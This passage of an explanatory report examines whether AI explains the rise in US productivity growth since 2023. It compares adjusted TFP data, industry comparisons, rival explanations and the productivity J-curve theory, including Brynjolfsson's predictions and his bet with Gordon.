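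There are good reasons not to take it entirely at face value. Adjusted TFP fell at annualized rates of more than 2% in both the first and second quarters of 2026, and it is hard to believe that American businesses were becoming less efficient that quickly. The series has always been volatile. An earlier edition of the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* put adjusted TFP growth at −1.63% in the second quarter of 2023 and 4.99% in the fourth.

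The method may also be overstating utilization now. If employers lengthen the workweek because they are reluctant to hire, the method will count some of the change as extra effort and subtract it from TFP, even if effort per hour stays the same. The San Francisco Fed acknowledges that the quarterly series also does not correct for imperfect competition or for the effects of labor and capital moving between industries, but considers it a better indicator of technological change than unadjusted TFP.

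The official annual BLS figures, which do not correct for utilization, also show no acceleration in 2025. TFP grew 0.8%, down from 1.5% in 2024, according to Wichita Liberty's *America’s Economic Engine Is Still Running — But It’s Losing Some Steam*, which summarized the agency's March release. This drop accounts for nearly all of the 2025 slowdown in labor productivity growth, since the combined contribution of capital and skill barely changed.

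### How recent growth compares with 1996–2004

Averages over several years are more reliable than any of these short-run readings. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, compared three periods using the San Francisco Fed's data. The last row below is what remains after subtracting adjusted TFP from labor productivity:

| Average annual growth, business sector | 1996–2004 | 2005–2022 | 2023 to mid-2026 |
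|---|---|---|---|
| Labor productivity | 3.3% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Utilization-adjusted TFP | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Capital deepening, skill and utilization (points) | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Labor productivity growth has recovered more than half of its decline after 2004, and the improvement has lasted three and a half years, so luck alone is a less likely explanation than it would be for 2025 by itself. But adjusted TFP accounts for only 0.2 points of the 1.0-point improvement. It accounted for about three fifths of labor productivity growth from 1996 to 2004, but little more than a quarter since 2023. Li finds that capital investment and utilization together have contributed 1.3 points a year since 2023, nearly double their contribution from 2005 to 2022.

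Later figures from the same source show faster TFP growth. *Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation* (Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan, 2026), a working paper dated November 30, reports that adjusted TFP has grown by an average of 1.16% since the first quarter of 2023, compared with Li's figure of 0.7% three months earlier. The two averages may cover slightly different quarters, but that probably explains only part of the gap, and data revisions probably explain most of the rest. A change of nearly half a percentage point in a three-year average is very large for a series that usually grows by about 1% a year.

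Whether 1.16% counts as an improvement depends on the baseline. It is more than twice Li's average for 2005–2022, though revisions may have raised that average too. Within their own data, Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan find no improvement:

| Average annual growth | Labor productivity | TFP | Utilization-adjusted TFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 2.31% | 1.21% | 1.24% |
| Last 10 years | 2.15% | 1.09% | 1.11% |
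| Since 2023 Q1 | 2.85% | 1.58% | 1.16% |

The ten-year averages include the years since 2023, which narrows the contrast for labor productivity. Without those years, labor productivity growth would average below 2%, while adjusted TFP growth would still average close to 1.1%. Both sets of figures show a clear pickup in labor productivity growth, but they don't establish whether growth in underlying efficiency has risen too. Federal Reserve Board staff economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also accept that productivity growth has risen. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, they conclude that most of the rise came before the current generation of AI, though they think growth may increase further as companies learn to use it.

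### The Stanford Takeoff Tracker

The indicators that Brynjolfsson's lab launched in June include the Takeoff Tracker, now called the Transformation Tracker. It follows 12 national indicators that should rise if AI is causing "explosive" economic growth, in which machines replace labor so thoroughly that a shortage of workers no longer limits output. The lab took three of the tracker's criteria from a 2021 paper by the Nobel laureate William Nordhaus, who concluded that such growth was not near.

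At launch, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) rated seven indicators neutral, three as mild evidence and two as strong evidence. Its July 1 update moved real interest rates from neutral to mild, making the count six neutral, four mild and two strong. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". It rated output growth, labor productivity growth and TFP growth neutral.

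Explosive growth would be far more dramatic than the "take-off" in Brynjolfsson's op-ed, so the overall verdict does not contradict him. The rating for labor productivity fits his claim less well, because the test behind it is not especially demanding. For each indicator, the lab fits a statistical model to data that typically run from 1997 to 2019. It then simulates thousands of possible paths after 2019, assuming the trend stayed flat at its 2010 level. If the indicator's latest one-year average is at or above the 80th percentile of those simulations, the lab calls it mild evidence, and at the 95th percentile, strong evidence. A neutral rating therefore means that labor productivity growth over the past year was not in the top fifth of what the lab would expect with no change in trend. The sample does include the boom years around 2000, which widens the range of growth that counts as normal.

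The two strong ratings went to capital's share of national income and to the share of software and research in the stock of business capital. Both had been rising for years before generative AI, and the lab deliberately counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence. Brynjolfsson wrote in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), a research note that accompanies the tracker, that "we are flying blind" and called for more timely evidence on where AI was creating value.

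## What besides AI could explain the faster growth?

Productivity growth picked up in 2022 or 2023, when few companies used generative AI, which produces text, images or code. AI therefore probably didn't start the pickup, though it may have contributed since. Slow growth in working hours can explain part of the faster productivity growth, and spending on data centers probably explains a smaller part. Comparisons between industries provide only weak evidence that AI is responsible, partly because productivity has risen so much in retail, which uses relatively little AI.

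### The pickup began before most companies used AI

In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, Syverson dates the faster growth from the middle of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He puts productivity growth since then at about 2.2% a year, up from 1.5% in the 2010s, and notes that AI investment was still quite small relative to the economy when the acceleration began. Syverson helped develop the J-curve theory, so he has no obvious reason to play down AI.

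Çakır Melek and Gallin, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, calculated in *The Future of U.S. Productivity* that productivity growth averaged 2.6% from the second quarter of 2023 to the third quarter of 2024. That was already more than twice the average of the decade before the pandemic. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve Board note that draws on Census Bureau data, reports that only about 18% of US firms had adopted AI even at the end of 2025. This share understates AI's reach if large companies adopt it first, but adoption was even lower in 2023.

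Annual productivity growth slowed in 2025. If AI had been the main cause all along, growth should have risen as adoption spread. But AI could still have added more each year while the contribution from something else shrank. Syverson allows for this, and thinks AI becomes a more plausible cause the longer the faster growth lasts.

Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, trace most of the pickup to factors older than generative AI. In an analysis mostly completed in June 2026, they conclude that AI's effects on aggregate productivity growth "appear to be small so far" and find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They still expect AI to have large and persistent effects on productivity eventually. Their paper deals mainly with generative AI, so it doesn't rule out Rock's view that the machine learning of the 2010s accounts for some of the growth.

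### Data center construction

Heavy corporate spending on AI could also raise measured productivity. *Productivity Bite*, a short Substack commentary, argues that data centers have driven a significant part of US growth and that building them takes a lot of capital and relatively little labor. Output per hour would then rise even if nobody used AI to work faster.

Much of the money goes abroad, however. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, because a server made in another country is not US output. The following hypothetical example uses an economy of $30 trillion with 160 million workers, which is close to the size of the US economy:

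| Hypothetical data center boom | Amount | Share of national total |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in spending over the previous year | $150 billion | 0.50% of GDP |
| Imported chips, servers and other equipment | $80 billion | 0.27% of GDP |
| Addition to GDP | $70 billion | 0.23% of GDP |
| Extra workers | 200,000 | 0.13% of workers |
| **Effect on output per worker** | | **about +0.1%** |

Imports remove more than half of the boost to GDP, and the extra workers remove about half of what is left. In this example, each extra worker produces $350,000 a year, nearly twice the national average of $187,500. If the projects needed 373,000 workers, output per worker would not change. Spending would have to rise by a similar amount the next year to repeat the boost, because spending that only stays high adds nothing more to growth.

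The real effect depends heavily on the import share. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, examine how the national accounts record the AI boom and describe its effect on the wider economy as "still only partly understood". Prices also matter, because productivity is based on real output, and spending that only covers higher prices does not add to it. Carollo and colleagues report sharp rises in the prices of memory chips and other data center inputs.

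Finished data centers can also raise productivity, because their servers add to the country's capital per hour and their owners can sell computing power with very few staff. If this were the main explanation, the gains would appear as capital deepening and would be largest in the information sector, while insurers and hospitals that only use AI would show little improvement. The San Francisco Fed's data fit the prediction about capital deepening, since capital and utilization account for most of the improvement since 2023. But the timing doesn't fit the start of the pickup. Syverson notes that AI infrastructure spending became obvious in the national statistics only by 2025, and productivity had grown faster in 2024.

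### Slower hiring after the pandemic

Productivity fell in 2022 because employers added hours faster than output grew. Once the new employees had learned their jobs, companies could raise output without adding many more people. That would temporarily speed up productivity growth even without AI.

Measured from 2021, the official figures closely fit a slump and recovery with no lasting pickup. Productivity fell in 2022 and then grew faster for three years, averaging 1.5% growth a year over the four years, the same as from 2007 to 2019.

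But 2021 was an unusual year to start from. Syverson thinks the jump in productivity during the pandemic was mostly an illusion, caused by changes in who was working and how intensively. If he is right, the fall in 2022 largely reversed that distortion. Productivity in 2022 was still about 2% above the level that growth of 1.5% a year since 2017 would have produced, so there was no shortfall to recover from. The rebound therefore probably explains less of the faster growth than the average from 2021 suggests.

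Since then, employers have had few new workers to hire. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in February that job creation and labor force growth had both been near zero in 2025 (Barr 2026, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*). Matthew Martin of the consultancy Oxford Economics said that slow labor force growth was holding down total hours worked (Marketplace 2026, *Labor productivity should show growth this week*).

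Fewer hours of work raise productivity if the remaining workers have more equipment each, or if short-staffed employers drop their least valuable work first. The increase isn't automatic, because fewer people usually produce less. By CSIS's figures, the equipment effect would add about 0.4 percentage points a year, or two fifths of the pickup since 2023, which is more than any other rival explanation for which there are estimates.

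If this explanation is right, productivity should rise wherever workers are scarce, whether or not employers use AI, and its growth should slow once hiring recovers. However, weak hiring can also reduce productivity. Nicole Cervi, an economist at Wells Fargo, told Marketplace that people who change jobs often find work that suits their skills better, so the low number of job changes may be holding productivity back. AI may also be one reason companies are hiring less, in which case the two explanations overlap.

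### Lower immigration

Immigration affects both total hours worked and the mix of workers. Suppose fewer immigrants arrive, which cuts total hours by 1%, and the lost hours would have produced half as much as the average hour. Output falls by 0.5% and output per hour rises by about 0.5%, although no remaining worker has become more productive. Lower immigration can also reduce productivity. If a construction company cannot find laborers, its engineers and machines may stand idle. Fleming therefore calls the effect on productivity ambiguous.

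If lower immigration were the cause, the gains should be largest in industries that depend on immigrant workers, such as construction and restaurants, whereas AI would be more likely to help offices. The timing also does not fit well, because productivity growth was already strong in 2023 and early 2024, when immigration was unusually high. The later fall in immigration could help explain growth in 2025, but not the start of the pickup.

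Fleming also raises a measurement problem with the payroll revision behind Brynjolfsson's op-ed. Many employers include unauthorized immigrants in the headcounts they give the BLS but leave them out of state unemployment insurance reports, which require names and Social Security numbers. The BLS uses those state reports for its benchmark revision, so the revision may remove real jobs from the count.

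If a quarter of the 1,029,000 jobs that the revision removed from the December 2025 count were real, the BLS now undercounts employment by about 0.16%. This undercount would overstate productivity growth by 0.16 percentage points if it all arose in one year, but would not affect growth if it had been the same size for years. Fleming thinks the undercount may have grown during 2024 and 2025.

### Work moving between industries

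National productivity can rise without any industry becoming more efficient if people move from low-output work to high-output work. In an economy that averages $100 of output an hour, shifting 1% of all hours from jobs producing $60 an hour to jobs producing $140 would raise national productivity by 0.8%.

Recent shifts of labor between industries have probably reduced productivity growth. Between 2019 and 2024, labor input grew fastest in transportation and warehousing, at 3.0% a year, and in health care and social assistance, at 2.5%, according to the BLS's *Total factor productivity increased in 12 out of 21 major industries* (2026). Health care needs many workers for each dollar of output. The information sector has been cutting jobs, yet data in the FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) imply that its output per worker was about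 four times the national average at the start of 2024.

Better evidence comes from the Kansas City Fed. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter*, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) multiplied each industry's productivity growth by its share of value added, which is output minus the goods and services an industry buys from others. These contributions totaled 1.2 percentage points a year in 2010–2019 and 2.5 points between the third quarter of 2022 and the second quarter of 2025. Because they come from growth within industries, movement between industries cannot explain much of the increase.

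But the gains came from a small part of the economy. Çakır Melek and Miller ranked industries by contribution, from lowest to highest, and found that those producing the first 64% of value added contributed nothing on balance. The remaining 36% provided the entire net gain. Growth before the pandemic was slower but more evenly spread. The recent concentration could have arisen because some industries adopted AI early, or because a few had good years for unrelated reasons.

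### New businesses and remote work

Syverson suggests the faster growth may have begun with the rise in business formation and job changes as the economy emerged from the pandemic. New companies can take customers and staff from less efficient ones, and workers can move to jobs that suit them better. He notes that the timing matches the start of the acceleration, which favors this explanation over AI.

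If new businesses were responsible, much of the gain would come from efficient companies replacing inefficient ones in the same industry, and companies that existed throughout would improve less. AI should raise productivity inside established companies too, so company records could distinguish the two explanations better than national data can. Few people have changed jobs recently, which suggests that at least part of the boost from new businesses should have faded by now.

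Remote work could help companies save on offices and recruit from a wider area, though it may also make new employees harder to train. Commuting time does not count as hours worked, so a shorter commute does not itself raise measured productivity. But if people use some of the time saved for unrecorded work, output rises while measured hours do not, and the official figure overstates productivity growth.

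The effects of remote work and AI are hard to separate by comparing industries, because remote work would mostly help office-based industries, which also use AI the most. Timing is more useful, because most of the switch to remote work happened in 2020, and a one-time switch should raise the level of productivity rather than make it grow faster for years. Remote work also does little for supermarkets or warehouses.

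### Did industries that use AI more speed up more?

If AI use is raising productivity, the industries that use it most should have sped up most. Çakır Melek and Miller found that between late 2023 and mid-2025, productivity tended to grow about 2 percentage points faster in industries where the AI adoption rate was 10 points higher. Adoption accounted for 19% of the differences in growth between industries. They caution that fast-growing industries may be quicker to adopt AI.

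This result concerns how fast industries grew, though, and is little help in judging whether they sped up. Output per worker in the information sector has grown by an average of 7.7% a year since 2010, so a similar correlation might well have existed before ChatGPT. When Çakır Melek and Miller looked at how much each industry's contribution had changed since the 2010s, adoption accounted for only 3% of the differences. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, even though manufacturing used AI less.

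Syverson ran a similar test, comparing each sector's contribution in 2019–2025 with 2007–2019. Sectors that used more AI improved more, but the relationship was too weak to rule out chance. Retail was the main exception, with low AI use and a large improvement. Without retail the correlation more than doubled, though Syverson admits leaving it out puts him on "thin statistical ice". His later period also includes several years before companies could use ChatGPT.

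Education complicates these comparisons. In *Industry-Level Growth, AI Use and the U.S. Postpandemic Recovery*, Bass and Leukhina (2025) found that productivity grew faster in industries that used more AI, but also in those with more college graduates. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, BEA economists Highfill and Samuels (2026) found that AI raised productivity and saved inputs in their baseline model. They estimated the effect indirectly because the national accounts have no separate entry for AI.

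TFP offers a stricter test because it removes the effect of buying more equipment and services. The table below uses the industries that Syverson names as the heaviest and lightest AI users, plus retail. The figures come from the BLS's *Table 1. Total factor productivity and related data, 2024* (2025), and the middle column is output growth minus growth in labor input:

| Industry, 2024 | AI use | Output growth minus labor growth | TFP growth |
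|---|---|---|---|
| Information | High | 5.0 | 0.8% |
| Finance and insurance | High | 2.0 | −0.8% |
| Professional and technical services | High | 2.8 | 1.2% |
| Mining | Low | 1.2 | 0.9% |
| Construction | Low | 1.5 | 1.2% |
| Accommodation and food | Low | 0.6 | 0.3% |
| Retail | Fairly low | 7.0 | 6.0% |

Output relative to labor grew much faster for the three heavy users, averaging 3.3 points against 1.1 for the three light users. But the heavy users' TFP grew more slowly on average, at 0.4% against 0.8%. They got more from each worker largely by adding capital and buying more from other companies. One year of data isn't conclusive, and this table also doesn't show whether growth sped up. Still, it gives little sign that AI had made its heaviest users more efficient by 2024.

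In 2025, TFP rose in only 7 of 19 major industries, led by wholesale trade, according to Targeted News Service's summary of the BLS release of November 20, 2026. That was down from 12 of 19 in the 2024 table, counting manufacturing as one industry, even as AI was spreading.

Labor productivity was also mixed. The BLS's *Productivity News Releases* show that in 2025 it rose in 15 of 30 selected service industries, 41 of 85 manufacturing and mining industries, and 35 of 46 trade industries. Output fell in 66 of the manufacturing and mining industries, so it fell in at least 22 of the 41 where productivity rose. According to the BLS's *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026), the largest gain among nondurable goods makers was 16.1%, in textile and fabric finishing mills, where AI seems an unlikely explanation.

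### Information companies compared with shops and wholesalers

Capital Economics cited rising output and falling employment in the information and communication industries as evidence for AI's role, and newer data strengthen its case. According to the FRED Blog, output per worker in the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centers, rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% for the whole economy.

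The sector has only 1.8% of the country's jobs but produces roughly 7% of real GDP because its output per worker is so high. Its growth of 13.7% is 6 percentage points above its average since 2010, and 6 extra points in 7% of the economy would add about 0.4 points to national productivity growth. This substantial contribution is the strongest industry evidence that AI is affecting the national figures.

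However, the sector's acceleration was less unusual than its growth rate. In both the sector and the whole economy, output per worker grew about 1.8 times as fast as its average since 2010. It also wasn't new for the sector's employment to fall while its output rose. In 2024, its output rose 4.1% and its labor input fell 0.9%, but its capital input rose 6.5%, so TFP grew just 0.8%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from building data centers, and a smaller part from programmers or editors who get more done with AI.

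Retail and wholesale trade also produced more with fewer hours in 2025. Productivity rose by 2.9% in retail and 4.4% in wholesale, according to the BLS. So the pattern that Capital Economics treated as a sign of AI also appeared outside the industries that make AI. Retailers and wholesalers may use AI to manage stock or set prices, but automated warehouses, online sales or the closure of weaker stores could also have raised their productivity.

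Retail productivity growth slowed in 2025, while wholesale growth sped up. The BLS's *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2025) put 2024 growth at 4.6% for retail and 1.8% for wholesale. Wholesale's 4.4% growth in 2025 was well above its average of 2.4% a year since 1987, according to the BLS's *Percent change in productivity*. Part of wholesale's growth looks like a recovery from the pandemic. Wholesale includes electronic markets, agents and brokers, who arrange sales between other businesses. Their productivity rose 12% to 15% in each of the last three years, according to FRED's *Labor Productivity for Wholesale Trade* (2026). But it had fallen 11.7% in 2021 and 8.2% in 2022, so growth over the five years averaged only about 3.5% a year.

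Industry figures are also much less certain than national ones. Wholesale output rose 2.7% in 2024 according to the BLS's labor productivity release, but fell 1.0% according to its TFP table. The 3.7 percentage point difference is larger than wholesale trade's acceleration in 2025.

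## Why would gains from AI arrive years after the technology?

To benefit from a major new technology, companies usually have to retrain people and reorganize work, which can take years. Official statistics record the cost of this work but mostly miss what it creates, so they understate productivity growth at first and overstate it later. This pattern, called the productivity J-curve, is a good reason to expect a delay, but it is weaker support for Brynjolfsson's claim that the US was entering a "harvest phase" in 2025. By his own formula, the statistics overstate productivity growth only once uncounted investment has slowed, and companies were still expanding their use of AI.

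### How uncounted investment distorts productivity

Suppose an insurer pays 50 employees to redesign its claims process so that AI can do part of the work. The new process will be useful for years, so it is a capital asset, and economists call the spending on it intangible investment. Syverson (2026) points out that if the same employees had built an office instead, standard accounts would have included the building in output. The accounts have no entry for the new process, so statisticians count the employees' hours but not what they made, and the insurer appears to have become less productive.

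A few years later, the insurer handles more claims with the same staff and computers. Statisticians count the extra output but not the asset that helped produce it, so they credit the gain to TFP.

Self-driving cars are an early example from AI. Companies invested about $80 billion in them between 2014 and 2017, when consumers had adopted very few. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, calculated that this spending could have lowered measured labor productivity by 0.1% a year for three years, if all of it took the form of labor.

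### The formula

The same chapter gives a formula for the error in TFP growth. Rearranged to show how far official growth is too low, it reads:

understatement = (zI/Y) × g(I) − (rK/Y) × g(K)

Here I is uncounted investment, z is its price, K is the stock of uncounted capital, r is what a unit of that capital earns in a year, and Y is measured output. As before, g is a growth rate. The first term is the output growth that statisticians miss, and the second is the capital growth they miss. If the second term is larger, the result is negative and official TFP growth is too high.

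In this hypothetical economy, true TFP growth is 1% in both years:

| | Early year | Late year |
|---|---|---|
| Uncounted investment, share of output | 1% | 2% |
| Growth of that investment | 60% | 5% |
| Income from uncounted capital, share of output | 0.5% | 2% |
| Growth of that capital | 40% | 15% |
| Missing output growth (points) | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Missing capital growth (points) | 0.2 | 0.3 |
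| **Measured TFP growth** | **0.6%** | **1.2%** |

Official TFP growth is 0.4 points too low in the early year (0.6 minus 0.2) and 0.2 points too high in the late year. Measured growth doubles between the two years, although companies are improving no faster.

Uncounted investment is still growing in the late year, so the error can change sign well before companies cut back. In the chapter's numerical example, measured growth is already too high in a period when uncounted investment rises by more than a third. If investment and capital both level off, the error disappears, even though companies keep investing.

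Brynjolfsson's 2.7%, however, was an estimate of labor productivity growth, which is calculated without subtracting capital's contribution. Uncounted investment distorts it only because that investment is missing from output, so growth in output per hour looks too slow for as long as uncounted investment grows faster than measured output. The extra output that uncounted capital eventually produces is real and belongs in labor productivity, but it is wrongly credited to TFP instead of capital deepening.

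### Electricity and computers

Electricity is the best-known precedent. About half of US factories still had no electric power in 1919, roughly thirty years after the modern form of alternating current came into use. Early adopters mostly wanted cheaper power. They replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the factory's layout, in which a central source drove all the machines.

The larger gains came when managers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, which made assembly lines practical. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the practice took up to thirty years to become common, partly because established companies were so good at the old way of working.

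National productivity followed a similar path. Growth was slow for about 25 years after 1890, sped up from 1915 to 1924, slowed again until 1932, and then averaged 2.7% a year from 1933 to 1940. Steam had taken even longer, nearly 50 years, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?*

Computers also spread slowly. They reached their long-run share of business equipment, about 5%, only in the late 1980s, more than 25 years after the invention of the integrated circuit. When Solow made his remark in 1987, computers had only just become common enough to matter much, and the productivity boom did not begin until 1995. It lasted until 2004.

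Brynjolfsson and his co-authors saw the second acceleration of the 1930s as a sign that AI could bring a second computer boom. Gordon, looking at the same history, regards 1995 to 2004 as a one-time exception to a long decline. Two or three cases are too few to settle the question, especially since economists picked them knowing that they had paid off. The chapter also includes examples of technologies that fell short of expectations, such as nuclear power, which never became too cheap to meter, and supersonic passenger flights, which ended.

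Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that US productivity growth in one decade explains less than 1% of the variation in growth in the next. The slow growth of the 2010s is therefore a poor guide to later growth and does not settle the question in Gordon's favor. But the finding is not evidence that growth will speed up.

### Evidence from companies

Company data are better evidence for the delay, because economists can compare many companies that bought computers at different times. Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found in 2003 that investment in information technology brought small productivity gains after one year and much larger ones over longer periods, peaking after about seven years. They attributed the delay to changes in business processes. Companies that install large planning systems, for example, almost always spend several times as much on redesigning work and training staff as on the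 hardware and software.

Seven years after ChatGPT's release is late 2029, so if generative AI follows the same timetable, most of its gains were still to come in 2025. Gains from the machine learning tools that companies bought in the 2010s would have been about due, which fits Rock's view that those tools were behind the recent growth.

Many companies may never get the gains. The 2019 chapter cites evidence that the most common result of such a large transformation is failure, and that productivity gains at some established companies roughly offset losses at others. Failed projects are a problem for the J-curve explanation because money spent on a reorganization that doesn't work creates no asset, so productivity is as low as measured.

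In March 2025, the law firm Wilson Sonsini gave Marketplace an example of the early dip in productivity. It had built an AI tool to review contracts for cloud services, but its lawyers still had to check the work. Annie Datesh, its chief innovation officer, compared the tool to a new employee who slows everyone down at first.

Brynjolfsson told the same program that AI would produce gains much faster than electricity did because people need no special hardware or skills to use it. This is plausible for a chatbot, but it fits poorly with the J-curve. If companies can use AI without much retraining or reorganization, they have little uncounted investment to make. The gains should then come quickly, and the J-curve would do less to explain weak productivity figures.

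### How much do the statistics miss?

Nobody records intangible investment directly, so *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) estimated it from stock prices. If investors value a company at more than the cost of its recorded assets, the paper treats the difference as a sign of assets that accountants missed. Across thousands of companies, each dollar of accumulated research and development was associated with about two to three dollars of market value.

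They had no comparable company data for computers and software. Instead they assumed that each dollar went with $10 of market value, based on an earlier estimate of about $12 that had a wide margin of error. Their results for the three kinds of capital were quite different:

| Type of investment | Error in official TFP by about the end of 2016 |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Very small, because investment had been steady for decades |
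| Computer hardware | Level 4.4% too low, but growth now about 0.2 points too high |
| Software | Level 18.2% too low, and growth still about 0.9 points too low |

By this estimate, hardware was late in its J-curve while software was still early in its own. The software figure depends heavily on the assumed $10, and smaller multipliers give a smaller error.

The published version of *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) puts true TFP 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017, down from 22% in the draft. The working paper's revised abstract gives 11.3% for the end of 2004. The 11.3% and 15.9% figures together imply that official TFP growth was about 0.3 percentage points a year too low from 2005 to 2017.

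That is a sizeable error, but it does not explain why growth slowed after 2004. In the 2018 draft, the correction raises growth more in the boom years than afterward:

| Annual TFP growth | 1995–2004 | 2005–2017 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 1.63% | 0.40% | 1.23 points |
| Corrected for intangibles | 2.53% | 0.85% | 1.68 points |

So the correction makes the estimated slowdown larger. The economists note that this could change if, in later years, each dollar of recorded investment came with more hidden investment. But the current estimate undercuts the popular version of the J-curve, in which the weak 2010s were mostly a dip before the gains.

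Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, applied a similar method to listed companies in five countries from 2006 to 2020. They found that official figures understated US TFP growth for almost the whole period, by as much as 1.6 percentage points in 2019, mainly because of software. The errors in France, Germany, Japan and the UK were much smaller. They concluded that the US was still in a phase of rapid intangible investment.

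These results are less direct than they look, because the researchers estimated each company's software partly from its industry's average and, when a country's result implied that investors valued an asset at less than it cost, replaced that result with the average for all five countries. They report that a different rule did not change their conclusions. The method also assumes that stock prices are right, which is a weakness because high prices can reflect monopoly power or excitement as well as hidden assets. During an AI stock boom, the method would produce a high estimate of intangible capital even if companies had built none.

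### Was 2025 the start of the harvest?

The formula implies that official figures overstate TFP growth only when uncounted capital contributes more to growth than uncounted investment does. There is no direct measure of either for AI, but signs in 2025, such as the data center boom and what Syverson describes as faster adoption by businesses, suggested that investment was increasing. If retraining and reorganization grew at a similar pace, official figures probably still understated productivity growth, and the US was probably still in the investment phase.

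However, infrastructure spending is only a rough guide to uncounted investment. A technology company can fill a data center with servers while insurers and hospitals change nothing about how they work. In that case, uncounted investment might have been growing slowly, but there would also be little uncounted capital to produce gains later.

The official productivity data don't look like a harvest. In a harvest, the output from hidden capital shows up as TFP growth because statisticians don't record the capital. But official TFP growth roughly halved in 2025, and most of the improvement in labor productivity since 2023 came from recorded capital and higher utilization.

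Productivity can also boom during the investment phase. In the boom from 1995 to 2004, official TFP growth was fast but still about 0.9 points too low by the 2018 estimate. A technology can be good enough to raise measured output while companies are still building the intangible capital around it. Brynjolfsson could therefore be right that AI was raising productivity even if he was wrong that the investment phase was ending.

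His reading is more plausible if "AI" covers more than one technology. The formula adds up the errors from each type of capital, so machine learning could be in its harvest phase while generative AI is still in its investment phase. Baily, Byrne and their co-authors, economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve, lend this some support in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025), which places generative AI's effect on productivity "largely in the future".

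Baily and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of invention. The light bulb raised productivity as it spread, but growth returned to normal once every workplace had one. The electric dynamo kept leading to new products and new ways of organizing factories, so its effect on growth lasted longer. They found "substantial evidence" that generative AI was more like the dynamo, and that it could also speed up research. But they warned that overall growth will rise only if generative AI more than replaces the fading gains from earlier information technology. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) later called the evidence "suggestive", though they still expected faster growth.

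### Can any data count against the theory?

The J-curve is compatible with both weak productivity growth, if companies are still investing, and strong growth, if the investment is paying off. Syverson writes that even persistently slow growth alongside wide use of AI would not show that AI was having no effect, and that the dip for earlier technologies could last well over a decade. He also thinks it is too early to say where AI is on the curve.

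This makes the theory a poor guide to any single year. If productivity had grown slowly in 2025, supporters could have called it the investment phase. The good figures are therefore weak evidence for the theory, and people who cite the theory as proof that AI caused the growth are assuming what they need to show.

But the formula limits how much growth can go unmeasured. In a $30 trillion economy, missing one percentage point of growth for a year requires uncounted investment to rise by at least $300 billion. Missing another point each year requires annual investment to rise by at least another $300 billion each time. After five years, companies would be putting at least $1.5 trillion a year, or 5% of output, into unrecorded retraining and reorganization. Investment on that scale should be easy to find in surveys and company budgets.

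Brynjolfsson and colleagues made a similar calculation for 2017. For AI to explain the whole shortfall in GDP growth since the financial crisis, companies would have had to make $2.70 to $4.10 of uncounted investment for every dollar of recorded AI investment. They thought this possible for 2017 but unlikely for earlier years, when AI spending was far smaller.

They also proposed a test of whether a technology is general-purpose. It does not qualify, at least at that time, if investment in it does not create economically significant intangible capital. The test is weak during a boom because their measure of intangible capital relies on stock prices.

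Company records would provide a better test. If the theory is right, companies that reorganized around AI from 2023 to 2025 should at first fall behind similar companies that did not, and then overtake them. If they have not done so by the early 2030s, the comparison with computers will have failed. National data would cast serious doubt on the theory if companies' spending on retraining and reorganization leveled off and TFP growth stayed weak for years afterward.

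### Brynjolfsson's earlier predictions

In 2021, too, Brynjolfsson said a takeoff was about to come. "I think we’re near the bottom of that J-curve right now", he told a conference, according to Brown's *How to prepare for the AI productivity boom*.

That June he and the economist Georgios Petropoulos made the same case in the Bruegel op-ed *The coming productivity boom*. Annualized productivity growth had reached 5.4% in the first quarter of 2021, and they saw reason to believe this was "not just a blip". They predicted a surge that would match or beat the 1990s boom, and wrote that most advanced economies were just passing the lowest point of a J-curve.

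The surge did not come on that schedule. The fast growth of early 2021 was probably a pandemic distortion, and productivity fell in 2022. The prediction has held up worse internationally. Bounfour and his co-authors found only small J-curve effects in Europe and Japan.

Still, US growth did pick up from 2023, and an error of two years is small for a process that can last decades. In the op-ed, Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos also gave reasons other than AI to expect a boom, including remote work and government policies that kept unemployment low. If they were right about the boom, AI may have caused only part of it.

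It is easier to judge Brynjolfsson's bet with Gordon that productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year in the 2020s. Gordon accepted that AI would raise productivity, but told Marketplace that recent inventions were minor compared to replacing horses with trucks. He doubted that AI could automate enough tasks to change the national figures much.

Brynjolfsson is ahead. Productivity grew an average of 2.1% a year from the end of 2019 to the end of 2025, according to March 2026 BLS figures cited by Bounfour and colleagues. It rose about another 1.8% in the first three quarters of 2026. If those figures hold, he needs growth of only about 1.1% a year from now until the end of 2029, the rate Gordon gave for the 2010s.

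## How much faster do people work with AI?

In most experiments, people finish suitable tasks faster with AI, often by 10% to 50%, but their weekly output probably rises by much less. In the most careful trial of early-2025 tools, experienced software developers worked more slowly with AI. Developers have probably sped up since then, though nobody has reliably measured by how much. AI companies report the largest gains, but these date mainly from 2026, after the year that Brynjolfsson's 2.7% estimate covers.

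### The first experiments

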